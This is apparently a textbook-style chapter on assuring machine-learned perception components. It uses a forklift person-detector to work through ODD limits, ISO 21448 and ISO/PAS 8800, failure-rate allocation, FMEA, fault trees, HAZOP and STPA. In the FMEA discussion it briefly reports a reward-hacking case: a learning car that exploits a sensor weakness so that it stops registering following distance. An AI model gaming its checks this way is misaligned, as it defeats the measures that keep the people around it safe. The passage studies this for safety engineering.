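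The operational design domain is the set of conditions of use, such as places, weather, users and speeds. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to derive one for a car that parks itself. They begin with a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and follow the chain of events around it, in which someone is present, the detector has to notice them, and the brakes have to work. They then identify the conditions each event depends on. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun and speed, while braking depends on speed and on whether the road is wet, snowy or sandy. Finally, they give each condition a unit and numerical limits. For instance, they divide fog into five bands by visibility, which is less than 60 metres in the thickest.

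They also let an algorithm refine the limits using simulated drives, and some of the results look wrong. One pair of learned rules applies above about 57 kilometres per hour in rain heavier than 1.84 centimetres per hour. The rules put the car inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better. This is the reverse of what an engineer would write. It probably reflects which drives were in the simulation, so learned limits need as much checking as a learned detector.

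The forklift's domain might be indoor aisles with a dry, level floor, at least 100 lux of light, and speeds up to 2 metres per second. The truck must be able to measure each condition, or the warehouse must be able to control it. A cheap sensor can measure the light. Nothing on the truck measures mist, so the warehouse has to keep trucks out of the aisle where it drifts from the freezer doors. A company can also abuse the domain by narrowing it until the detector looks good. If the designers declared that the truck operates only where nobody crouches, the detector would pass its tests more easily, but people would still crouch near the truck.

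Requirements on data partly replace the missing definition of a person. The team might require images of at least 3,000 different people crouching or kneeling, in every uniform worn on the site and across the whole range of light. It might also require that annotators draw a box around anyone who is at least one-fifth visible, and that no person appear in both the training and the test images. As Salay and colleagues point out, a team can check the collected data against such requirements and use coverage of the listed conditions as a substitute for completeness. However, this check cannot detect conditions missing from the list, and the team overlooked orange vests in front of orange shelves.

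The requirement for behaviour outside the domain is much easier to write. If the light falls below 100 lux, the detector must send a "cannot see" signal, so that the speed limiter applies its lower cap and the truck can stop in less than 0.3 metres. An engineer can test this requirement by lowering the lights with a dimmer switch.

### Functional insufficiency in the car standards

ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and colleagues studied, deals with malfunctions, so it is a bad fit for a detector that misses the worker in the orange vest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which it defines as either of two things:

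- the specification of the intended function is insufficient at the level of the whole vehicle;
- the specification or the performance of the electrical and electronic elements that carry out the function is insufficient.

The distinction also applies to the forklift, although it isn't a road vehicle. Suppose the requirements cover people standing or crouching on the floor but not anyone on the bottom shelf. A detector that misses the leaning worker then meets its requirements, and the specification is insufficient. If the requirements do cover her and the network still misses her, its performance is insufficient. More training images may fix poor performance, but they won't fix a gap in the specification, because nobody would know to collect the images needed. The distinction is less clear for a learned component than for ordinary software, because the training images are part of the specification.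 ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, extends both car standards to AI. According to ISO's summary (ISO, 2024), it addresses undesired behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements from that model, a reference lifecycle, and guidance on managing datasets. The part on supervised learning covers how to define the input space more closely, restrict insufficient outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds. The document also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance without sensing the surroundings.

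ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level process, so the numerical safety target has to come from there. It also sets no detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology is changing too fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its risk is acceptably low. This is reasonable for a first edition, but two companies could both follow the document and approve detectors of very different quality.

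A full standard under the same number is at an early stage. In October 2026, ISO registered its first two parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements, leaving particular methods such as machine learning to later parts. Work on two technical reports began in June. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and the other will apply the 2024 document to automotive use cases.

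### From hours to encounters

Suppose the forklift's hazard analysis has produced a target of one dangerous miss per million hours of operation. A dangerous miss is an encounter, meaning an occasion on which a person is in the truck's path, where the protective function fails to stop the truck in time. The detector has no opportunity to miss anyone in an empty aisle, so a rate per hour isn't much use to its developers. If a truck has two encounters an hour, the rate converts like this:

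10⁻⁶ misses per hour ÷ 2 encounters per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter

The whole protective function may therefore fail in one encounter out of two million. The laser scanner provides part of this protection. Suppose it fails to react in one encounter out of 1,000, counting both breakdowns and people above its beam. A dangerous miss needs the scanner and the detector to fail together, so the detector's share is:

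5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The detector may miss one person in 2,000, provided it does no worse with the people the scanner misses. The calculation also makes no allowance for brake failure, which would need its own share in a real allocation.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a probability of failure for a frozen network, even though its mistakes are repeatable. If 1(x) is 1 when the network gets input x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use, then:

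P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of 1(x) × P(x)

Training determines which inputs the network gets wrong, but how often it fails also depends on how often those inputs occur in the warehouse. The 5 × 10⁻⁴ requirement therefore applies to the network and the warehouse together.

This is also why the designers need limits for separate conditions. A single average would let a detector do superbly with people standing in the open and miss most of those who kneel. An illustrative division might look like this:

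| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector may miss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and in full view | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Partly hidden by goods | 6% | 3 in 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crouching, kneeling or leaning | 3% | 3 in 1,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Light between 100 and 150 lux | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All encounters | 100% | | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is within the limit, but only for this mix of encounters. If the warehouse stacks goods in the aisles, and the share of partly hidden people rises from 6% to 16% with correspondingly fewer in full view, the average becomes 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the same detector exceeds its limit. The average is also a poor guide to any one worker's risk. Someone who spends every shift at the low shelves faces a permitted miss rate six times the overall limit, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable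 before it approves the table.

### From encounters to frames

Developers usually score a detector one image, or frame, at a time. The common measure is recall, the share of the people in the images that the detector finds. Suppose its recall is 99%. A worker steps out from behind a rack, and the camera takes five frames of her before the truck reaches the last point at which it can brake in time. The truck will brake if the detector finds her in any of the five.

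Suppose the detector's recall is 99% per frame. If its errors in the five frames are independent, the chance of missing her in all of them is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If a person missed in one frame is missed in all five, the chance is 10⁻². The limit is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the same recall per frame could put the detector five million times below the limit or 20 times above it, depending on whether the errors coincide.

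Real errors are likely to occur together in nearby frames. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same vest against the same shelves, and whatever caused the network to miss the person in one frame is probably still there in the next. To meet the limit, the detector can miss at most 5 people in 10,000 in every frame they appear in. With 99% recall per frame and five frames per person, this means that at least 19 in 20 missed frames must come from people the detector finds in another frame.

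A detector with higher per-frame recall can therefore be more dangerous. A detector with 98% recall and scattered errors would miss about three people in a billion. One with 99.9% recall would miss one in 1,000, twice the limit, if all its errors fell on the same kneeling workers. The designers should write the requirement for the whole encounter. In each listed condition, the detector must report the person in time to brake, with no more than the stated share of misses. Per-frame recall still gives developers a quick sign of progress while they train the network.

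### An aircraft braking system, worked through

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, has worked through a calculation of this kind from an aviation safety objective down to a test set. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves out that function.

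The earlier study rated a failed warning as minor because the pilot is still the main protection. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure condition a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, the study allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to misses by the learned component. It halved this figure because an average flight passes two such signs, so the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

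The number of images follows from the aircraft's stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network must work from 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers about 46 metres. Braking at up to 6 metres per second squared takes about another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images.

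The system confirms a sign when the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If every image is an independent trial with the same probability p of a miss, then:

P(no confirmation) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network could miss up to about 17.7% of images if the rule required five sightings instead of six, but only about 8.7% if it required seven.

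The last step is the amount of data. A miss rate measured on a finite set of images will differ somewhat from the true rate. Pai allows a difference ε of 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and a probability δ of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. A standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) = 26,393

The network is allowed to miss one sign in ten, which is a surprisingly high rate for a safety device. Whether this is acceptable depends on the assumption that the misses are independent. If they coincided completely, the system would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times more often than the target allows. Pai concedes that consecutive video images are correlated and that the independence condition "is not met", but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must later verify them on realistic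 sequences without assuming independence.

That defence holds because the requirements still include the original one, that the whole component miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Pai also claims that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is true only if the misses are independent. A team that checked only the rate per image could approve a detector that never detects one sign in ten. The 26,393 samples also have to be independent, so 12 images of one sign don't count as 12 samples. At one image per sign and two signs per flight, the team would need about 13,000 flights.

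One derived requirement doesn't fit with the others. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows two misses. By Pai's formula, a network that misses exactly one image in ten would have three or more misses in about one set out of nine, so a network that met the main limit would repeatedly break this one.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign, and that the mix of inputs stays stable. The calculation covers missed signs but leaves false alarms for later work, and Pai says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic. The method is still worth copying because it records each assumption next to the number that depends on it. An engineer who doubts the pilot's three seconds can change the figure and see how many images are left.

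### Dividing one failure per 10,000 hours

Car makers may soon have to divide a permitted failure rate among learned components to meet an international standard. In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on a standard for AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and US experts. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said its main aim is to set quantitative indicators. The failure rate for automated driving must not exceed one per 10,000 hours of operation, and developers have to divide this figure among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

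The announcement doesn't define a failure, so it's hard to say how strict the figure is. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, the rate would permit 100 failures every day. That could be tolerable if a failure is an object that one sensor misses and another detects, but it would be alarming if a failure is a collision. For comparison, the loosest level in IEC 61508 permits at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours in a continuously operating function.

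Whether the division is valid depends on how the subsystems combine. If the car has four subsystems and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the car, limiting each to one failure per 40,000 hours limits the car to one per 10,000. This is true even if the failures are related, because subsystem failures that happen together count as one failure of the car. The forklift's calculation was riskier because it multiplied the failure rates of two protections, which is correct only if they fail independently.

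Even where simple addition works, it covers only failures of the listed subsystems, so it would leave out an accident like the forklift's slide on spilled oil. Dividing the target by scenario adds another problem, because the mix of scenarios varies. Suppose developers assume heavy rain for one hour in 50 and allow one failure per 1,000 hours of it. Failures in heavy rain then account for a fifth of the total allowed. In a city where it rains that hard for one hour in ten, they would account for all of it. If one end-to-end network does all the driving, there are no separate subsystems to divide the target among.

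Dividing the safety target among subsystems is a reasonable way to give each development team a limit to design to, as long as the standard defines a failure and states the assumed mix of scenarios. It doesn't show that any subsystem can meet its limit, because no one knows a new detector's miss rate until they have trained and tested it.

### Detectors that pass the same tests

Suppose the forklift's detector meets every limit in the table. The team then retrains it on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The new detector may also meet every limit but behave differently in the warehouse. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that training can produce a different model even when the data stays the same, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

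D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in those random numbers. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on blurred or pixelated images, so the ordinary test could not distinguish the better copies from the worse ones. The same thing happened with a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar cameras.

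Later work shows that ordinary test scores still give some information about performance on changed data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on several kinds of changed data and found that those with better ordinary scores usually did better on the changed data too. This supports choosing a good detector over a poor one, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two detectors with equal scores. However, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) found cases where models with better ordinary scores did worse on the changed data, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score meant choosing a worse one for the new conditions.

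In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) made practical use of the ambiguity by training a set of models to agree on the labelled training data and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. A small number of extra labels was then enough to choose among the models. On the forklift, one detector might have learned to look for high-visibility vests and another for the shape of a body. The two get the same score if everyone in the test images wears a vest, but they disagree on an image of a visitor in a grey coat. Someone reviewing that image can pick the better detector, and will also notice that the table of conditions has no row for people without vests.

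Adding the row is the designers' most direct remedy for underspecification, but it only works for differences that somebody has found. They should also approve one particular set of weights rather than the procedure that produced it, because running the procedure again will produce a different detector.

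## Finding how a learned component can fail in operation

The forklift's detector now has a limit on how often it may miss people in each listed condition. Failure analysis covers what the truck does when the detector is wrong, which these limits don't describe. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the German car industry's quality centre, lists failure analysis as the fourth of seven steps in an FMEA: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. The forklift's designers did the structure and function analyses when they divided up the truck and specified the detector.

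### An FMEA of the person detector

A functional FMEA starts from what a function must deliver and, for the moment, ignores how it works inside. The detector must deliver a list of people, each with one second of positions and the time of the image. The team asks how each piece of that output could be wrong. The list can leave out a person or include one who isn't there. A position can be wrong, the message can be late, and the detector can lose track of which positions belong to whom. An illustrative table might look like this:

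| Failure mode | Cause in operation | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | A worker in an orange vest crouches in front of orange shelves | Truck does not brake for the worker | Laser scanner, but only for people its beam can reach |
| False person | A polished steel door reflects a worker in another aisle | Truck stops for nothing | Gentle braking keeps the load on the forks |
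| Wrong position | A pallet hides a worker's legs, and the network places the worker 2 metres too far away | Truck brakes a second late | Laser scanner, with the same gap |
| Late output | The processor overheats and takes 400 milliseconds instead of 100 | Truck travels 0.6 metres further before braking | The controller can reject a message whose image is too old |
| Flickering identity | Two workers cross, and the detector treats one of them as a new person | Controller cannot tell that the worker is walking into the path | One second of positions in each message, which does not help if the detector has just restarted the record |

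The causes column lists only conditions that the truck encounters in the warehouse. Several of these conditions lead to failures because of gaps in the training data or labelling mistakes, which need a separate analysis.

Filling in the table changes the requirements. A test that counts only missed people would score a worker reported in the wrong position as a success, so the team has to add a limit on position error, such as 30 centimetres for anyone within 6 metres. One needless stop for a false person is harmless, but if the truck stops ten times an hour, the shift supervisor will ask for a higher reporting threshold, and the detector will then miss more people. The effects column should therefore describe the effects of frequent failures as well as single ones.

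High confidence on unfamiliar input doesn't have its own row because it shows up as a missed person or a false detection, but it can also defeat a control. Suppose the designers have the truck slow down whenever the detector gives a shape between a 20% and a 50% chance of being a person. A worker carrying a large sheet of cardboard, unlike anyone in the training images, might score 2%, the same as an empty aisle, so the truck wouldn't slow down. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) gives the equivalent example of a scan of unusual anatomy for which the model's prediction is "confident but spectacularly wrong". The team should check whether each control depends on the detector's own confidence score.

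### Does FMEA suit learned components?

Salay and colleagues think that the failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies to learned components as it stands. They accept that neural networks have some faults of their own, such as a poor training set, but argue that these faults can only raise the component's error rate. The component then fails by giving a wrong output for some input, as most software does. They treat stranger cases the same way. For example, a car that learns by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they stop registering the distance. Salay and colleagues trace this to a fault in the reward, so it falls within the standard's existing guidance.

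Khlaaf (2023), writing for the security company Trail of Bits, takes the opposite view in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf argues that FMEA is a hardware technique that relies on measured rates of random failure, whereas software fails systematically. Khlaaf also argues that FMEA focuses on parts and so misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

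The first objection applies only to the ratings. The forklift's table contains no failure rates, and using it has already led to a new requirement. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, includes AI models in its scope and describes software FMEA as a study of functions and of logical rather than physical failures. It agrees with Khlaaf about the numbers, stating that software has no statistically sound failure probabilities, but it keeps the method. The guide reports no trial of FMEA on an AI model, so it is better evidence that the industry recommends the method than that the method works.

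Khlaaf's objection about emergent failures is stronger. Even VDA concedes that an FMEA leaves out risks from states nobody has specified or modelled, and considers this especially significant for software. But Khlaaf would still keep component-level analysis as part of a wider assessment of the system.

Salay and colleagues are right that a missed person is the same failure whether a neural network or hand-written code misses them. But "a wrong output for some input" is too coarse a description for the forklift, because when identity flickers, each message may be reasonable on its own and the harm comes from the sequence. Their paper also describes a hazard with no wrong output, in which a driver stops monitoring the steering because the automation seems so capable. They recommend broadening the standard's definition of a hazard to cover such cases, which implies that failure analysis isn't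 enough. A team should use FMEA to list the detector's wrong outputs, and other methods to find hazards that arise between functions.

### How the functions combined in the Uber crash

The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a hazard can form between functions. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about three seconds. The software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

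The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for a second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent braking for false alarms and relied on the human operator to act in the meantime, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

Each of these weaknesses might have looked tolerable in its own row of an FMEA. A changing label is a small error if the car keeps following the object. Discarding old positions can be defended because a bicycle moves differently from a car, and a one-second delay seems acceptable if somebody is watching the road. But the control for each weakness was another function, and the weaknesses occurred together. The designers had specified both the delay and the discarding of positions, so neither was a malfunction.

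An FMEA team that traced the effects of a changing label into the tracking software might have found the lost history. The team would have been less likely to find how that loss combined with the delay and the distracted operator, because FMEA considers one failure at a time. The crash therefore supports Khlaaf's second objection, although it wasn't a test of a well-run FMEA. The investigators also found Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks inadequate.

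### Rating an error that repeats

Coils burn out at some average rate, but the detector misses the crouching worker in the orange vest every time, so its "occurrence" rating depends on how often that situation arises. Suppose a truck has two encounters an hour, 3% of them are with people who are crouching, kneeling or leaning, and one in 500 of those involves an orange vest in front of orange shelves:

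2 × 0.03 × 0.002 = 0.00012 misses per hour

That is one miss in about 8,300 hours. A fleet of 20 trucks, each working 16 hours a day, would have a miss every 26 days. If the company then gives everyone orange vests and the share rises to one in 50, the fleet will have a miss every two or three days with no change to the trucks.

The occurrence rating therefore applies to a detector under a particular condition, and each important condition needs its own row. The team should also treat the first report of a miss differently from the first report of a burned-out coil. All 20 trucks run the same weights, so if one misses the worker in the orange vest, they all will, whereas a coil burning out on one truck probably doesn't mean the others are faulty.

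Ranjith, who works at the drug company Sanofi, suggests basing occurrence partly on validation data, so that 94% accuracy, for example, means a failure rate of about 6%. This is a bad rule because accuracy combines different kinds of mistake. Suppose the forklift's test set has 10,000 images, 2,000 of which show a person, and two detectors each make 600 mistakes. Both are 94% accurate. Detector A's mistakes are all missed people, so it misses the person in 30% of the images that show one. Detector B misses nobody but reports a person in 600 of the 8,000 empty images.

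The mix of images is different in the warehouse. If only one image in 100 shows a person, detector A's accuracy rises to 99.7%, although it still misses three people in ten. Detector B's accuracy falls to about 92.6%. Anyone who rated occurrence from accuracy would therefore choose detector A, even though it is more likely to lead to a person being hit.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a better measure, the probability of misclassifying a random input in operation. This is the same idea as Pai's probability of failure for a frozen network. They also point out that only some mistakes affect safety. Mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red mostly causes delay. The measure still assumes that successive inputs are independent, but video frames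 are not.

Ranjith tells readers to consider real-world performance and how often each scenario occurs, and warns that accuracy can fall by 8% to 15% when a hospital uses different equipment. These warnings are sound, but they contradict the rule.

The detection rating has a similar problem. A test before delivery might find the cause of a failure, but that doesn't help a worker if nothing on the truck detects the failure in time. A supplement to the car makers' FMEA, called monitoring and system response, addresses this by replacing occurrence with the frequency of the failure in use, and detection with the quality of monitoring. The Japanese Standards Association's official list of corrections, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), gives monitoring the worst rating, 10, if the response comes too late. The deadline is the shortest time in which the fault could lead to a hazardous event,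 not the longest, as the first edition mistakenly said.

The forklift needs 2.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If a worker leans out 12 metres ahead, it has 4.7 seconds to begin responding, but at 4 metres it has only 0.7 seconds. A check that takes one second to detect a frozen camera would be quick enough in the first case, but the rating is 10 because it is based on the second. Missing a person is also rated 10 whenever the scanner can't detect them, because nothing else on the truck will.

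### From multiplied ranks to action priorities

Even with careful ratings, the risk priority number can put failures in the wrong order. The valve that stays shut has ratings of 10, 2 and 3, for a product of 60. A warning buzzer that is slightly too quiet might have ratings of 4, 4 and 4, for a product of 64, so it would rank above the valve failure, which leaves the truck with no brakes. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. Multiplying them also lets a good detection score offset the severity of a fatal failure. Quality Digest (2020) describes one failure rated 10, 8 and 3 and another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance.

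AIAG (2008), the North American car industry's standards group, had already suggested that the number should not be the main measure of risk. In 2019 AIAG and VDA replaced it in their joint handbook with a table of action priorities, and SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its own FMEA standard. The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection (D). In condensed form, it reads:

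| Severity | Occurrence 8–10 | Occurrence 6–7 | Occurrence 4–5 | Occurrence 2–3 | Occurrence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | High | High | High, or Medium if D is 1 | High if D is 7–10, Medium if 5–6, otherwise Low | Low |
| 7–8 | High | High, or Medium if D is 1 | High if D is 7–10, otherwise Medium | Medium if D is 5–10, otherwise Low | Low |
| 4–6 | High if D is 5–10, otherwise Medium | Medium, or Low if D is 1 | Medium if D is 7–10, otherwise Low | Low | Low |
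| 2–3 | Medium if D is 5–10, otherwise Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

According to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software maker Relyence, High priority means that the team must either improve the controls or document why the existing ones are acceptable. The team should find an improvement at Medium priority and may do so at Low. The monitoring supplement has a separate table based on severity, frequency and monitoring, in which a failure with a severity of 9 and a frequency of 2 or 3 has Low priority if its monitoring rating is 1, the best possible rating.

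The new table rates the deadly failure High and the annoying one Medium, although both scored 240, but it rates both the stuck valve and the quiet buzzer Low. It is also less strict about the most severe failures. According to Quality Digest, the old method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. The handbook recommends a management review of these failures only when their priority is High or Medium.

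This leniency is a problem for learned components. Suppose the team rates a missed person 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which makes the priority High. If someone lowers occurrence to 3, the priority drops straight to Low. A one-point change in the least reliable of the three ratings can therefore remove the most dangerous failure from the list of required actions. For a learned component, the team should keep every row with a severity of 9 or 10 open until it has evidence for each condition, whatever priority the table gives.

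### What fault trees, guide words and control loops add

Fault trees work in the opposite direction from an FMEA, starting from the event to avoid. For the forklift, a simplified tree would be:

- The truck hits a person in its path if **either**
  - the brakes do not respond to a stop command, **or**
  - no stop command arrives in time, which requires **both**
    - that the detector gives no correct and timely report, **and**
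    - that the scanner gives no stop signal, because it has failed **or** because the person is above its beam.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the collision. One is a stuck valve, and another is a missed person plus a broken scanner. A third is a missed person above the beam, even though nothing on the truck has broken. The FMEA table lists the scanner as the control for missed people, but the tree shows that the leaning worker has no second protection.

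VDA advises against calculating probabilities from a fault tree for software in most cases, because reliable statistics don't exist. A learned component may be an exception, since developers can estimate its miss rate for a stated mix of conditions. Multiplying that rate by the scanner's miss rate is valid only if the misses are independent.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "other than" and "late", to each element of a design. "No" and "late" produce rows that the forklift's FMEA already has. "Part of" adds a new row, in which three workers walk close together and the detector reports two. If the truck plans to pass beside the two, it may hit the third. The guide words help the team consider deviations it might otherwise miss. VDA notes that HAZOP has a limited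 ability to find risks from interactions and doesn't assess how large each risk is.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find hazards that arise from interactions between components. Analysts define the losses to avoid, then draw the system as control loops in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong duration. Finally, they look for situations that could lead to each unsafe case and write requirements to prevent it.

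On the forklift, one such command is releasing the brakes. Suppose the truck stops a metre from the leaning worker. At that distance the worker's back fills the image, so the detector no longer recognises a person and sends an empty list. The scanner detects nothing at floor level, so the controller releases the brakes and the truck moves forward. The FMEA has a row for a missed person, but the effect it lists is a failure to stop, which doesn't cover a truck that stops and then moves again. The remedy is to require that, after stopping for a person, the truck must not move until the detector has detected them leaving or somebody presses a button.

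People can be part of the loops too. A supervisor who keeps getting complaints about needless stops may raise the detector's threshold, and workers who have learned that the truck always stops may start stepping in front of it. An analyst who draws the supervisor and the workers as controllers can record these changes, but the FMEA form only has a column for effects on the truck.

According to VDA, STPA takes much longer to document than classical methods, requires a detailed model of the control logic, and does not rank risks. For the forklift, it would make sense to use guide words to fill in the FMEA, draw a fault tree for the collision, and use STPA only for the loops that involve braking, restarting and people.

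### HAZOP on three levels for an underwater vehicle

Standard guide words come from chemical plants, where "less" could mean too little water in a tank. Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted them for machine learning in a method called HILLS, described in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). They tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle's camera sends images to a neural network, which locates objects, and the vehicle uses the result to plan a path.

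HILLS divides the analysis into three levels:

- At the system level, the elements are things like hardware and data transmission. Applying "no" to the flow of images from the camera gives "no action". If the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it off course. Remedies include a second guidance system that uses sound.
- At the lifecycle level, the elements are stages of development such as data collection and labelling. "Less" now means too little data, and the new guide word "incapable" means that annotators can't label some of the data.
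- The inner level covers the network itself. Analysts treat each layer as an element if there are no more than about five, and otherwise group the layers into blocks.

Only a problem at the system level counts as a hazard. Problems at lower levels, such as low prediction accuracy, are "latent hazards", which can cause harm only through the rest of the vehicle. The method also covers deliberate attacks, for which the researchers added the guide word "perturbed". They suggest that teams that have already dealt with every hazard can stop before the inner level, because remedies at higher levels are usually easier.

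The system level is the most convincing part and largely ordinary HAZOP. The inner level is weaker. One row lists "less layers" as the cause of imprecise output and deeper layers as the remedy, which is general network-building advice and has little to do with docking a vehicle. The lifecycle level also has gaps. In two of its rows on labelling, the remedy is to keep the classifier's accuracy or reliability above X, with no value given for X.

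The links between levels are also tentative. One rule is to look for a causal connection wherever the same guide word appears at two levels, such as "no" in "no action" and "no localisation". The researchers admit that this works only if the analysts chose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects through conditional probabilities, but its probabilities are illustrative. The case study shows that analysts can fill in the tables at all three levels, but not that the additional levels find hazards a normal team would miss, because the researchers didn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle.

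Dong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suggest a way to find the missing X. A HAZOP deviation often has several causes and several consequences, so analysts can't turn the results directly into a fault tree and first write each hazard as a chain of events from an initial cause to a final consequence. The causes go at the bottom of the tree and the consequence at the top. The team can then set a tolerable probability for the top event and use it to derive a limit for each component, including the network. If the network doesn't meet its limit, the team retrains it or changes another part of the vehicle.

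### How machine learning practitioners reacted

A method for finding hazards helps little if the people who build learned components won't use it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. The interviews concerned social and ethical risks, such as a chatbot that treats people from poorer areas worse, rather than physical injury. Eleven of the practitioners were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers.

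The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed each method for ten minutes and talked through how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before. The order of the methods alternated between interviews to avoid favouring one.

Participants strongly agreed that both FMEA and STPA would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They found it easy to name individual failure modes but doubted that they could find all of them. Some thought a model, especially a large one, would be hard to divide into functions because its features have no clear boundaries. Participants liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose, but worried that its control loops would oversimplify social relationships. Several already knew something like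 FMEA, but STPA was mostly new to them and seemed to need more training and coordination.

They saw their employers as the biggest obstacle. Companies reward product teams for launching features, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". What they said about their employers is more reliable than their opinions of the methods, because they had worked in these companies for at least a year and had known the methods for a few minutes. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and none completed an analysis. The paper's description of FMEA also reverses the detection scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect, which would raise those failures' priority.

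Rismani and colleagues also report a concern about systems with no defined application, or with many, such as large language models. The forklift's team could fill in the effects column because it knew that the truck wouldn't brake if a person went undetected. Developers of a general-purpose model often don't know what their customers will connect it to.

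## Finding failures in the data and training process

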